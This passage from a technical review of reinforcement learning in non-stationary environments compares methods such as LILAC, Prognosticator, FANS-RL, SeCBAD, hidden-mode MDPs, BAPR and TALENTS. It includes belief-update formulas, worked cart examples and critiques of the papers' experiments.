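The same $w$ appears in the reward and in the policy, so LILAC's training, like that of other latent-conditioned policies, does not reward probing for information to use in the current episode or the next. This weakness did not show in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, where an agent learns about the task by attempting it.

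### How LILAC runs

LILAC has five neural networks. They are the policy (or actor), the critic, the encoder, a decoder that predicts next states and rewards, and a recurrent network that forecasts the next embedding. Each episode goes as follows:

1. The recurrent network receives the previous episode's embedding and outputs a distribution for the next one. The agent samples $w_i$ from it. In the first episode, a vector of zeros stands in for the previous embedding.
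2. The agent acts for the whole episode with $\pi(a \mid s, w_i)$ and stores the trajectory as one unit.
3. It draws a batch of stored episodes, and the encoder computes an embedding for each from its complete trajectory.
4. It updates the actor and critic by soft actor-critic, with the embedding as an extra input.
5. It updates the encoder to reconstruct the episodes better, to agree with the forecasts and to reduce the critic's error. It also updates the decoder and the recurrent network.
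6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times before the next episode.

The critic also receives the embedding, so episodes with different goals no longer conflict in the replay buffer, as they do in ordinary soft actor-critic. The agent can therefore reuse old episodes when similar conditions return.

The actor trains on embeddings that the encoder computes in hindsight, but acts on a forecast. If the forecast is poor, the policy carries out the wrong task, and because $w_i$ stays fixed, the error lasts until the episode ends.

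### The experiments

Xie and colleagues tested LILAC in four simulated environments, one of them in two versions. A formula with a fixed cycle drives each change.

| Environment | What changes | Length of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm that reaches for an unseen goal | Place of the goal, on a circle of radius 0.1 | 12.6 episodes |
| Half-cheetah (a two-legged runner) | Target speed, from 0 to 3 | 12.6 episodes |
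| Half-cheetah with wind | Target speed as above, and wind force from 0 to 20 | 12.6 and 31.4 episodes |
| Minitaur (a four-legged robot) | Mass, from 0.25 to 1.75 | 20.9 episodes |
| Open world, where the agent collects pellets and avoids obstacles | Wind direction, and how far each action moves the agent | 31.4 and 50.3 blocks of 100 steps |

The open world never resets, but the agent knows that the dynamics change after every 100 steps.

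Besides soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimization, the comparison included stochastic latent actor-critic (SLAC). SLAC learns a latent state for each time step to handle partial observability, but it has no mechanism for carrying information from one episode to the next, so it must infer the task from the opening steps of each episode. The arm and half-cheetah experiments also included an oracle, a soft actor-critic policy that receives the true goal.

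With three random seeds per method, LILAC had higher and steadier returns than all three competitors in every environment. SLAC was not very successful at inferring the task, and its returns rose and fell with the cycle. LILAC's lead over SLAC is evidence that information from earlier episodes helps, but it doesn't show that this information has to take the form of a hidden task variable. Testing that would require an agent with a general-purpose memory that lasts across episodes, which the comparison didn't include. SLAC's trouble on the arm seems to be a failure of learning rather than a lack of evidence, because the reward is the negative of the exact distance to the goal, and a handful of such distances is enough to locate the goal.

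Xie and colleagues then moved the arm's goal by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 radians per episode, and LILAC did about equally well at all four speeds. An agent that assumed the goal had stayed where it was would miss it by 0.02 at the slowest speed and by 0.08 at the fastest, so LILAC's similar returns suggest that it learned the rotation and did not just reuse the last goal. With a fixed goal, LILAC matched soft actor-critic, so its extra components did not reduce its performance there. It did somewhat worse with moving goals than with a fixed one, which Xie and colleagues attribute to imprecise forecasts.

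The test varies how far the goal moves, though, and not how predictable its movement is. A goal that advances by 0.8 radians every time is as easy to forecast as one that advances by 0.2, once the agent has learned the rule. None of the environments included randomness in the change between episodes, although the DP-MDP allows for it. The experiments don't show how LILAC would perform if the goal sometimes reversed direction or moved by a varying amount.

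Most of the tested changes do not fit the definition of a DP-MDP if $\theta$ is just the physical quantity that changes. For example, the half-cheetah's target speed follows a sine curve, so after a target of 1.5 the next is 2.22 on the way up and 0.78 on the way down. The agent cannot predict the next target from the current one alone, but the recurrent network can because it also remembers earlier embeddings. Adding the direction of change to $\theta$ would make this example fit the definition, but the encoder could not infer that direction from the single episode it sees. The network's memory must therefore be partly responsible for the results.

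Xie and colleagues suggest addressing the fixed embedding by encoding the part of the episode that the agent has seen so far and combining the result with the forecast, as in Bayesian filtering. They also concede that it may be unrealistic to assume that $\theta$ never changes during an episode. They added the word "structured" to the title of the conference version, *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Continual Structured Non-Stationarity* (2021), and the method is limited to changes of that kind.

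### Forecasting performance instead of the parameter

An agent can also prepare for the next episode without estimating $\theta$. Prognosticator, the algorithm in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020), estimates how well a given policy would have done in each past episode, fits a curve to the estimates and extends it to future episodes.

The agent tried other policies in the past, so the algorithm has to reweight what it recorded. If policy $\beta_i$ was in use in episode $i$, the estimated return of a new policy $\pi$ in that episode is

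$$\hat{J}_i(\pi) = \sum_t \Big( \prod_{l \le t} \frac{\pi(a_l \mid s_l)}{\beta_i(a_l \mid s_l)} \Big) \gamma^t r_t$$

The product gives more weight to rewards that followed actions $\pi$ would have chosen more often. A least-squares fit then turns the estimates for $k$ past episodes into a forecast for episode $k+1$, and the forecast is a weighted sum of them. For a straight line through four episodes it is

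$$\hat{J}_5 = -0.5\,\hat{J}_1 + 0\,\hat{J}_2 + 0.5\,\hat{J}_3 + 1\,\hat{J}_4$$

Suppose policy A would have returned 10 in each of the four episodes, and policy B would have returned 3, 5, 7 and 9. Extending these trends in a straight line gives a forecast of 10 for A and 11 for B in the next episode. Because B did worse in every past episode, no method that averages past returns with positive weights can prefer B, however heavily recent data are weighted. Prognosticator follows the gradient of the forecast, so it changes the policy in the direction that should increase future returns. For nonlinear trends, Chandak and colleagues fit sine and cosine curves.

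The method needs no model of the dynamics, the reward or how they change. It reduces the problem to one number per episode, so the number of states doesn't affect it. But it requires every policy's return to change smoothly over time, and a DP-MDP does not require this. If $\theta$ usually stays the same but sometimes jumps to a new value, the last $\theta$ predicts the next one well, but a smooth curve will miss the jumps in the returns.

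Like the DP-MDP, Prognosticator assumes that the agent's actions do not affect the change. This assumption does not hold for part of Chandak and colleagues' motivating example, a driving system whose tyres wear down, because wear depends on how the system drives.

The reweighting is the other weak point. If a new policy makes each of 150 actions 10 percent more likely than the old one did, the product is about 1.6 million, and if it makes each of them 10 percent less likely, the product is close to zero. Estimates from long episodes can therefore be very noisy. A second version of the algorithm reduces the noise by giving little weight to episodes that the new policy would rarely have produced, but this introduces some bias.

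Chandak and colleagues compared both versions with an agent that learns only from its latest data and one that learns equally from all past data. They used three simulated tasks: setting insulin doses for a patient whose body changes, recommending items whose appeal varies with the season, and reaching a moving goal. In each task, they varied the speed of change, starting from no change.

In the recommendation and goal tasks, the agent that learned from all data equally did best when nothing changed, but it and the other competitor fell behind quickly as the changes became faster, while Prognosticator's performance dropped much less. In the insulin task, doses are continuous and the reweighting is especially noisy, so the plain version of Prognosticator did no better than learning from all data equally, and only the noise-reduced version did well. Each result is the best of 2,000 hyperparameter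 settings per algorithm and task. Someone who deploys an agent in a changing world cannot try that many, and Chandak and colleagues report that Prognosticator is sensitive to the setting that controls exploration.

Neither paper compares the two approaches directly. Xie and colleagues argue that a single policy that must keep adapting will lag when conditions change fast, whereas LILAC feeds a different embedding to the same policy. This is plausible for conditions that resemble earlier ones. For conditions the agent has never met, LILAC's policy has no relevant experience to draw on either, while forecasting a policy's return at least gives a direction in which to adjust it.

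### Separate factors for separate changes

*Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) improves on LILAC with a method called FANS-RL. It replaces LILAC's single embedding with separate embeddings for the dynamics and the reward, each with its own learned transition rule. FANS-RL also learns which state variables each embedding affects, and it gives the policy only the variables that can eventually influence the reward. If the change is gradual, a further penalty discourages large steps in the embeddings, and the estimate from the end of one episode becomes the starting point of the next.

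The table shows average returns on the half-cheetah over ten runs. The TRIO method first trains on a set of changing tasks and then tracks how the hidden parameters evolve.

| What changes between episodes | Soft actor-critic | LILAC | TRIO | VariBAD | FANS-RL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | −113.4 | −70.1 | −76.0 | −75.5 | −32.6 | −24.4 |
| Target speed | −131.5 | −60.1 | −53.1 | −61.0 | −38.7 | −10.9 |
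| Wind and target speed | −105.3 | −45.6 | −52.6 | −38.6 | −36.2 | −15.2 |
| Which joint fails | −30.5 | −19.4 | −21.9 | −17.3 | −15.1 | −9.6 |

LILAC closes between half and two thirds of the gap between soft actor-critic and the oracle, while FANS-RL closes between three quarters and nine tenths. The standard deviations are large, up to 47, and when both wind and speed change, FANS-RL's lead over LILAC and *VariBAD* is not statistically significant.

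In these four settings, FANS-RL also updates its estimate only between episodes, so its lead over LILAC does not come from correcting the estimate during an episode. When Feng and colleagues removed components one at a time, they found that the factored representation contributed most.

In the last row of the table, a random joint fails at the start of each episode. The previous episode contains no clue about the next failure, so forecasting cannot explain why LILAC still did better than soft actor-critic. A more likely reason is that the embedding keeps data from different failures apart while the critic learns. If so, some of LILAC's advantage elsewhere would have the same source.

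Feng and colleagues also checked whether a condition that returns gets the same embedding as before. The embeddings were almost the same at moments in episodes 31, 188, 234 and 408 when the target speed was about 1.67. The distance between embeddings grew with the difference in target speed. An agent with such an embedding can recognise a condition it last met hundreds of episodes ago.

FANS-RL learns the structure at the start and then keeps it fixed, which limits the changes it can adapt to. Feng and colleagues expect an agent that learned under changing gravity to do badly if the wind starts changing instead.

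Like LILAC, FANS-RL requires the timing of abrupt changes to be known. *DynaMITE-RL* (Liang, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Markov rule for $\theta$ but lets each value last for an unknown time, so the agent must also infer when it changes. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), the hidden parameter drifts at every time step rather than between episodes, and it may return to earlier values.

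## When the parameter changes within an episode

In a DP-MDP, $\theta$ changes only between episodes, so the agent knows when a change may happen. A robot that walks from concrete onto ice gets no signal that $\theta$ has changed, and neither does video-call software when the connection slows down. An agent that treats $\theta$ as constant will average the old and new conditions, as it did when someone swapped the cart without telling it.

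The agent can do better if it allows for a change at every time step. Let $p(\theta' \mid \theta)$ be the probability that $\theta$ moves to $\theta'$ in one step. The belief after a transition is then

$$b'(\theta') \propto \sum_{\theta} p(\theta' \mid \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a, \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

The only addition to the HiP-MDP update is $p$, which spreads the belief over the values $\theta$ may have changed to. This now happens at every step, rather than once per episode as in the DP-MDP.

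Most researchers assume one of three patterns for $p$: $\theta$ switches among a few values, stays constant for a while and then jumps to a new value, or drifts gradually.

### Switching between hidden modes

Choi, Yeung and Zhang proposed the hidden-mode MDP in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (1999). The environment has a small number of modes, each mode is an MDP, and the agent cannot see which one is active. A lift in an office building, for example, might have one mode for the morning rush, one for the evening rush and one for quiet periods.

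Later papers differ on whether the mode may change at every step. In the original model, a mode "evolves with time according to a Markov chain", so it can change at any step, but the transition probabilities can make changes arbitrarily rare. A mode that continues with probability 0.99 per step lasts 100 steps on average.

Allowing for even a small chance of switching greatly changes the agent's belief. Suppose a wheel slips with probability 0.9 per step on ice and 0.1 on concrete, and the agent starts with even odds. After ten steps without a slip, an agent that assumes a constant surface gives odds of 3.5 billion to 1 for concrete. If the wheel then reaches ice, this agent needs ten slips to return to even odds. For an agent that allows for a switch with probability 0.01 per step, the belief in ice stays at about 1 percent however long the wheel grips. One slip then raises it to 9 percent,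 a second to 50 percent and a third to 90 percent.

A hidden-mode MDP is a special case of a POMDP, but Choi and colleagues argue that treating it as a general one makes it needlessly complex. With 3 modes, 100 visible states and 4 actions, a general POMDP has 300 combined states and 4 × 300 × 299 = 358,800 free transition probabilities. The hidden-mode model has 3 × 4 × 100 × 99 for the three MDPs and 6 for the chain that governs mode changes, 118,806 in all. Choi and colleagues learn them with a variant of the Baum–Welch algorithm, which alternates between estimating how likely each mode was at each step and refitting the model with those estimates as weights. This took less data and time than learning a general POMDP. Choi, Zhang and Yeung then looked for ways to solve these problems directly too, in *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (2001).

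Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, object that the planning methods need the transition and reward functions of every mode and take too much computation to be practical. Their alternative, Context Q-learning, keeps a separate table of action values for each mode and uses a statistical test on recent states and rewards to detect a change. When an earlier mode returns, the agent resumes with the old table instead of relearning it. Choi's dissertation, *Reinforcement learning in nonstationary environments*, criticises such relearning in agents that only give recent experience more weight. However, Context Q-learning assumes that the agent knows the order of the modes and only has to detect when they change.

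A Markov chain also restricts how long a mode lasts, since the chance of leaving is the same at every step. If the average stay is 100 steps, about one stay in ten ends within the first ten steps. Rush hours vary less in length than that. *Solving Hidden-Semi-Markov-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Hadoux, Beynier and Weng) therefore models the modes with a semi-Markov chain, in which the length of a stay can have any distribution.

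The agent then has to track how long the current mode has lasted as well as which mode it is. Let $h_m(k)$ be the chance that mode $m$ ends after exactly $k$ steps, given that it has lasted that long, and let $q(m' \mid m)$ be the chance that $m'$ comes next. One way to write the update is

$$b'(m, k+1) \propto \big(1 - h_m(k)\big)\, T_m(s' \mid s, a)\, b(m, k)$$

$$b'(m', 1) \propto \sum_{m,k} h_m(k)\, q(m' \mid m)\, T_m(s' \mid s, a)\, b(m, k)$$

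The model is still a POMDP, but with 3 modes and stays of up to 100 steps, the belief has 300 entries instead of 3. The larger belief lets the agent treat a surprising transition as noise early in a rush hour and as a likely change of mode near the rush hour's usual end.

### What an agent learns if it ignores the modes

Amiri and Magnússon (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, study what happens when an agent runs standard algorithms on the visible state alone. Their model is the hidden-mode MDP in all but name. They conclude that the algorithms converge in spite of the switching. For a fixed policy, the learned values are

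$$V = \Big(I - \gamma \sum_m \pi(m) P_m\Big)^{-1} \sum_m \pi(m)\, r_m$$

where $\pi(m)$ is the long-run share of time in mode $m$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P_m$ and $r_m$ are the mode's transition matrix and rewards. These are the values of a single MDP that averages all the modes. Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, likewise settles on the best policy for the averaged MDP.

That policy can be poor. Suppose the cart's brake sometimes jams, so that $\theta$ is 2 while it is free and 0 while it is jammed. The brake changes state with probability 0.01 per step, and pushing subtracts 1.3 points per unit of strength. The average $\theta$ is 1, so a full push loses 0.3 points on average and the best policy for the averaged MDP never pushes.

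An agent that tracks the brake can do much better. A single full push reveals the brake's state almost perfectly, because the two predicted moves are ten standard deviations apart. The agent's best plan is to push at every step until the cart fails to move, then try again every 20 steps until it moves. This earns 0.28 points per step, compared with 0.35 for an oracle.

The formula also needs a condition that Amiri and Magnússon leave out. Their proof treats the next state and the next mode as independent once the current state is known, but both depend on the current mode. Suppose the modes almost never switch, the next state is almost always A in the first mode and B in the second, and the only reward is 1 per step in state B in the second mode. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and either mode equally likely, the average value of starting in A is about 4.5, but the formula gives 2.25. A learning agent's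 estimate for A would settle close to 0, because the agent would visit A almost only in the first mode. The result holds if the mode is independent from one step to the next, or if only the reward depends on it. In their simulation of a radio link with four channel conditions, the learned values came close to the formula's, so the error can be small in practice.

Amiri and Magnússon justify ignoring the mode by proving that, in the worst case, no method can identify it better than guessing. In their worst case, all modes have the same transitions and the agent's record leaves out the rewards, so the record contains no information about the mode. The proof does not show that an agent should ignore the mode when the record does contain information about it, as it does with the brake.

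### Stable stretches with abrupt breaks

Many conditions change to values the agent has never seen, rather than alternating among a few known modes. The bandwidth of a network connection, for example, may hold steady for a while and then drop to a new level. *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) models this by drawing a new $\theta$ from a prior at each break, independently of the last one. Data from before a break are therefore useless for estimating the new $\theta$, but the agent has to infer when the break happened.

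Their method, SeCBAD, keeps a probability for every possible number $G$ of transitions since the last break. Let $x$ be the newest transition and $h(g)$ the chance of a break after $g$ transitions. The update is

$$P'(G = g+1) \propto P(G = g)\,\big(1 - h(g)\big)\; p(x \mid \text{last } g \text{ transitions})$$

$$P'(G = 1) \propto \sum_g P(G = g)\, h(g)\; p(x \mid \text{prior})$$

If the recent data predict $x$ well, the current stretch probably continues. If the prior alone predicts it better, a break becomes more likely. The belief about $\theta$ is a weighted average over all values of $G$:

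$$b(\theta) = \sum_g P(G = g)\; p(\theta \mid \text{last } g \text{ transitions})$$

In the swapped-cart example, suppose the agent has pushed the old cart ten times, estimates $\theta$ at 1 and expects a break once in 80 steps. The next push moves the cart by 2. The probability density of that move is about 0.00002 for the old cart and 0.13 for a new cart drawn from the prior. Even allowing for how rare breaks are, the agent is 98.7 percent sure that one has occurred, and its estimate rises to 1.85. The estimate of the agent that assumed no breaks rose only to 1.09.

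A smaller change takes longer to recognise. If the push moves the cart by 1.5, the probability of a break is only 5 percent after one such move and about 75 percent after three.

SeCBAD uses neural networks to learn the predictions in these formulas. A recurrent encoder reads only the transitions since the supposed break and outputs a normal distribution over an embedding, and a decoder reconstructs only those transitions. *VariBAD* reconstructs the whole episode from one embedding, which pushes the embedding towards an average if the episode contains several values of $\theta$. SeCBAD's policy receives a summary of the belief, as *VariBAD*'s does. The number of possible values of $G$ grows with every step, so to save computation the agent uses only the most likely one when it acts. During training, SeCBAD relies on noisy readings of the true condition from the simulator.

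Chen and colleagues first tested the inference alone on a 4 × 5 grid, where one hidden square gave a reward more often than the others and moved from time to time. They used exact formulas instead of networks to compare SeCBAD's belief with an ordinary belief update along the same path. SeCBAD's belief followed the moving square closely, while the ordinary update took more steps to adjust to each move.

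Chen and colleagues then tested full agents on five simulated robot tasks in which a target direction, speed or position changed abruptly. SeCBAD scored higher than *VariBAD*, FANS-RL and a policy with a general recurrent memory. FANS-RL and the recurrent policy did relatively well in two tasks where a single transition is enough to reveal the target, but much worse where the agent needed to combine evidence from several steps. In the task with a changing direction, SeCBAD followed the target while the other three agents mostly stayed near one spot. In longer episodes with more changes, SeCBAD's reward per step hardly changed, but *VariBAD*'s fell.

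SeCBAD does not need an accurate estimate of how often breaks occur. A constant rate of 1 in 80 worked about as well as rates estimated from simulated episodes. The cart example shows why, since the agent would still be 88 percent sure of a break after the first push if it assumed a rate ten times lower. A constant rate also makes $\theta$ follow a Markov rule, so the semi-Markov refinement seems to have added little in this task.

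Another test simulated a video call in which the agent sets the sending rate from seven network statistics. A fixed rule such as "send less when the delay rises" fails because the delay also rises when the route becomes longer. Over three random seeds, SeCBAD beat all the competing methods and came very close to an oracle given the true network conditions.

### Gradual drift

Now suppose nobody swaps the cart, but its wheels slowly wear or pick up dirt, so that $\theta$ takes a small random step after every push:

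$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim N(0,\, 0.01)$$

The belief stays normal. Each random step adds 0.01 to its variance, and each full push adds 25 to its precision. If $v$ is the variance after one push, the variance after the next is

$$v' = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{v + 0.01} + 25}$$

| Full pushes | Variance if $\theta$ is constant | Variance if $\theta$ drifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
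| 1 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.0078 | 0.0159 |
| 10 | 0.0039 | 0.0156 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.0156 |

The variance stops falling when a push removes as much uncertainty as the drift adds. Setting $v' = v$ gives $v^2 + 0.01v - 0.0004 = 0$, whose positive solution is about 0.0156. The agent's estimate therefore keeps a standard deviation of about 0.125 however long it practises. If the agent stops pushing, the variance rises by 0.01 per step, and after 24 steps the estimate is less certain than it was before the first push.

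The agent's estimate also gives unequal weight to past data. Once the variance has settled, the update is

$$\text{new mean} = \text{old mean} + 0.39 \times (\text{observed move} - \text{old mean})$$

The latest push gets 39 percent of the weight, the one before it 24 percent, and the last five together 92 percent. This weighting is a simple case of the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a quantity that drifts.

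A cruder agent might take the plain average of its last $n$ pushes. Its error has two sources, because a short window leaves a lot of noise and a long one includes pushes from when $\theta$ was different:

| Pushes in the average | Variance from noise | Variance from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.029 | 0.033 |
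| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.328 | 0.329 |

The best window here is four pushes, but it still does worse than the weighted average. An agent that uses its last 100 pushes does worse than one that uses only the latest.

How much the agent should rely on past pushes depends on how fast the parameter drifts, which it usually has to guess. If the random steps have a variance of 0.0001, the latest push should get a weight of 5 percent, and if the variance is 0.25, it should get 88 percent. Guessing too low can do more harm than guessing too high. When the true variance is 0.01, an agent that assumes a value 100 times too small ends up with an error variance of 0.096, about six times the best possible. If it assumes a value 100 times too large, its error variance is only 0.037, because at worst it relies on the latest push alone.

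A method designed for gradual drift adapts slowly to abrupt breaks. After the swap from $\theta = 1$ to $\theta = 2$, the drifting-cart agent's estimate would be 1.39 after one push and would take five pushes to pass 1.9, whereas the break-detecting agent's estimate was 1.85 after one push. But the break detector assumes that all pushes since the last break are equally relevant, so with slow drift it would keep using outdated pushes until the mismatch was large enough to look like a break.

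An agent can also use several memory lengths at once. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* describes an agent that keeps several copies of its learned successor-feature parameters in a chain, rather than a belief about $\theta$. The first copy learns from new experience, each later copy changes more slowly, and neighbouring copies pull each other closer. Successor features predict what the agent will encounter in future, and multiplying these predictions by a vector of reward weights gives the value of an action.

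The tests used a maze with a varying chance of slipping, and simulated robots whose body mass followed a noisy wave. Over five random seeds, methods that protect earlier learning did better than methods that reset part of the network to keep it adaptable. The chain of successor features worked best when the mass varied a lot, and chains of six or nine copies learned better than chains of three. When the mass varied mildly, applying the chain to ordinary action values worked better.

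These results are only indirect evidence about drift within an episode. The formal model lets $\theta$ change at every time step, but the robots' mass changed only once every ten episodes. None of the competing agents inferred $\theta$ either, so the experiments do not show whether using several memory lengths works better than maintaining an explicit belief about $\theta$.

### A sticky belief about reversed motors

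*BAPR* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) also tests switching beliefs in continuous control, with a robot in which some motors suddenly run backwards. On a simulated half-cheetah, each of four modes reverses a different three of its six motors, and the mode changes every 250 steps. The agent knows the four possible patterns but not which one is active.

BAPR trains one policy for a reference mode. A separately trained network estimates from each transition which motor signals must have caused it, and the agent compares this estimate with what each mode would have produced. The agent then identifies the most likely mode and flips the signs of the policy's actions to compensate. With $M$ modes, the belief update is

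$$\bar b(m) = (1-h)\, b(m) + \frac{h}{M-1}\big(1 - b(m)\big), \qquad b'(m) \propto \bar b(m)^{0.98}\, e^{\ell(m)}$$

where $h = 0.002$ is the assumed chance of a switch and $\ell(m)$ measures how well mode $m$ explains the last transition. The belief is called sticky because it expects the mode to persist. The exponent 0.98 makes it forget as well, since it shrinks the influence of old evidence by 2 percent per step. Evidence from 100 steps ago keeps only about 13 percent of its weight.

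In a study with ten random seeds, BAPR identified the mode correctly 98.55 percent of the time and typically took three steps to detect a switch. It earned an average return of 3,297, compared with 3,422 for the same policy given the true mode, 2,287 for soft actor-critic and 2,046 for an agent that learns a recurrent context. Without compensation, the reference policy earned 340. Zhang and colleagues had set criteria for success before the study, including beating soft actor-critic on at least eight seeds. BAPR beat it on seven, so the study failed by their own standard, although the average gain was large. BAPR also had the advantage of extra training data with mode labels.

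There is less evidence for the belief filter itself. On a simulated two-joint arm whose mode changed every 50 steps, Zhang and colleagues compared the filter with a version that inferred the mode from the latest transition alone. The filter identified the mode 81 percent of the time and the simpler version 51 percent, but the filter's return was slightly lower (−6.76 against −6.47), a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier group of five seeds, the filter had done clearly worse. Its higher accuracy probably did not raise the return because many errors have little effect. Reversing a motor matters only in proportion to how hard the policy is driving it at that moment, and the accuracy figure does not distinguish harmless errors from ones that greatly reduce the return.

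On the same arm, a policy that received the belief as an input and had to learn how to respond to it did much worse, with a return of −14.4. This suggests that it helps to build in what the engineer knows about the effect of $\theta$, provided that the knowledge is correct. BAPR could not compensate in this way for an unknown mass or friction.

### Partners whose strategy is hidden

When an agent works with or against another agent, the other's strategy is also a hidden parameter that may change without notice. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts the ways of handling this into five categories of increasing sophistication. An agent can ignore the change, forget old data, prepare responses to certain types of opponent, learn a model of the opponent, or reason about how the opponent is reasoning about it. The survey also distinguishes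 opponents that change smoothly from those that change abruptly.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* introduces TALENTS, an agent that plays a version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. A neural network learns an embedding of strategies from recorded games, and a clustering algorithm groups the embeddings into a limited number of types. The agent then learns a suitable response to each type by practising with simulated partners of that type.

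With a new partner, the agent keeps a weight $w_c$ for every type $c$. After seeing the partner's action $a$, it updates the weights in two steps:

$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\; p(a \mid o, c)^{\eta}, \qquad w'_c = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observed, $K$ is the number of types, $\eta$ is a learning rate and $\alpha$ sets how readily the agent expects a change. The method, called fixed share, comes from the theory of online prediction. With $\eta = 1$, fixed share is the belief update for a hidden-mode model in which the partner picks a new type at random with probability $\alpha$ at each step. No type's weight can fall below $\alpha/K$, so the agent can always return to a strategy it had nearly ruled out.

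Fixed share also has a guarantee that does not depend on the partner following a Markov chain. Over $T$ steps, the agent's total prediction error exceeds that of the best sequence of types with $m-1$ switches by at most the order of

$$\sqrt{T\big(m \ln K + m \ln (T/m)\big)}$$

The excess per step therefore shrinks towards zero if switches are rare. The paper concludes that with a novel partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the most similar known strategy, but the bound does not establish this because it concerns predictions of the partner's actions, not the game score. An agent that makes a small prediction error at a critical moment can still lose many points.

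To test the sharing step, the experimenters replaced the partner with one of a different type halfway through the game. The version without sharing could not adjust its belief to the new partner and earned less in the second half. With twelve partners it had not trained with, TALENTS scored higher than two other methods in three of four kitchen layouts. In the fourth, which strictly divides the work between the players, it did worse than the simpler of the two methods, probably because many of its practice partners there were too incompetent for it to learn much.

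In an online study with 119 people, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. The study compared complete agents, so it does not show how much of the gain came from updating the belief during play. The update also ignores the possibility, allowed by the paper's formal model, that a partner changes strategy because of what the agent does.

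## How a hidden task variable differs from ordinary hidden state

An agent can treat an unknown bat weight, a traffic mode or a partner's strategy as one more component of a POMDP's hidden state without losing anything. A separate task variable $\theta$ adds a restriction, because the designer specifies in advance how $\theta$ can change and what can influence it. Whether this helps depends on whether the restriction is true of the environment and whether the agent could have learned it from data anyway.

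### Five sets of assumptions

Any transition function for the pair splits into two factors:

$$T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a) = T(s' \mid s, a, \theta)\; p(\theta' \mid \theta, s, a, s')$$

The second factor determines how $\theta$ changes, and the models differ mainly in what that change can depend on. Khetarpal and colleagues order several of the models by this dependence, from a task that never changes to one that changes in response to the agent.

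| Model | How $\theta$ moves | Do actions affect $\theta$? | What the agent observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMDP | $\theta$ has no special role and moves with the rest of the hidden state | They can | Observations that may reveal only part of the state |
| HiP-MDP | Constant within an instance, with an independent draw for the next | No | The whole state except $\theta$, and the start of each instance |
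| DP-MDP | Constant within an episode, then one step of a Markov rule | No | The whole state except $\theta$, and the start of each episode |
| HM-MDP | Switches among a few modes by a Markov chain, at any step | No | The whole state except the mode |
| Mixed-observability MDP | Can change at any step, depending on $\theta$, the visible state and the action | They can | One part of the state exactly, the rest only indirectly |

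Khetarpal and colleagues call a change passive if only outside causes drive it, active if the agent's actions drive it, and hybrid if both do. Hidden-mode and dynamic-parameter MDPs cover passive change, while mixed-observability MDPs cover all three kinds.

A model that assumes a restriction the environment violates can lead to poor estimates of the hidden variable. Suppose a delivery robot's load changes only at the depot. A hidden-mode model assumes the same chance of a change at every step, so the robot is too uncertain about its load on the road and too slow to update its estimate at the depot. A mixed-observability model lets the next value of $\theta$ depend on the robot's position, so it can represent that the load changes only at the depot.

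### What the restriction saves

Choi and colleagues count the transition probabilities a learner has to estimate. With $M$ modes, $N$ visible states and $K$ actions, the general POMDP has $M^2N^2K$ and the hidden-mode MDP has $N^2MK + M^2$.

Take 10 visible states, 5 modes and 4 actions. The POMDP has 50 hidden states, so its table has 4 × 50 × 50 = 10,000 entries. One MDP per mode takes 5 × 4 × 10 × 10 = 2,000. The same kind of counting works for the cases in between:

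| What the next mode depends on | Entries for the visible state | Entries for the mode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the mode is fixed | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| The current mode | 2,000 | 25 | 2,025 |
| The current mode and the action | 2,000 | 100 | 2,100 |
| The current mode, the action and the visible state | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| All of these and the next visible state | one joint table | | 10,000 |

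Most of the reduction in entries comes from assuming that the next mode and the next visible state are independent given the current ones. Letting the mode switch adds only 25 entries, and letting actions influence the switching adds another 75. The reduction grows with the number of modes. With 20 modes, the POMDP has 160,000 entries and the hidden-mode MDP has 8,400.

The belief also shrinks, from 50 entries to 5. An agent that sees $s$ exactly already knows that at least 45 of the 50 entries are zero, so this saving is smaller than it looks, but it matters for a planner that computes a policy over all possible beliefs without exploiting the zeros. As with the underwater vehicle, the saving does not depend on how the hidden variable changes.

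Choi and colleagues compared learning a hidden-mode MDP with learning a general POMDP on a small traffic problem. Cars from two directions share one lane, and a controller decides which side may go. There are 8 visible states, 2 actions and 3 hidden modes, which differ in how often cars arrive from each side. The POMDP has 1,152 transition probabilities and the hidden-mode MDP has 393. Both learners did poorly with very little data, but over 20 runs the hidden-mode learner's error fell much faster as the data grew, and it took far less computing time. On larger problems, with several hundred states and a few modes, the POMDP learner could not finish in a reasonable time. Choi and colleagues reported in 2001 that planning directly with the hidden-mode model took several orders of magnitude less memory and time than solving the equivalent POMDP.

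The data in these experiments came from environments that had hidden modes, so the results show the benefit of a correct restriction but not the cost of a wrong one. Learning can still be hard when there are few unknowns, as the combination-lock tasks showed for agents that never learn which task they had.

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks instead of tables, so the counts do not carry over directly. A network with a general memory may learn on its own that some hidden quantity stays constant. Only experiments can show how much a separate variable helps such a network.

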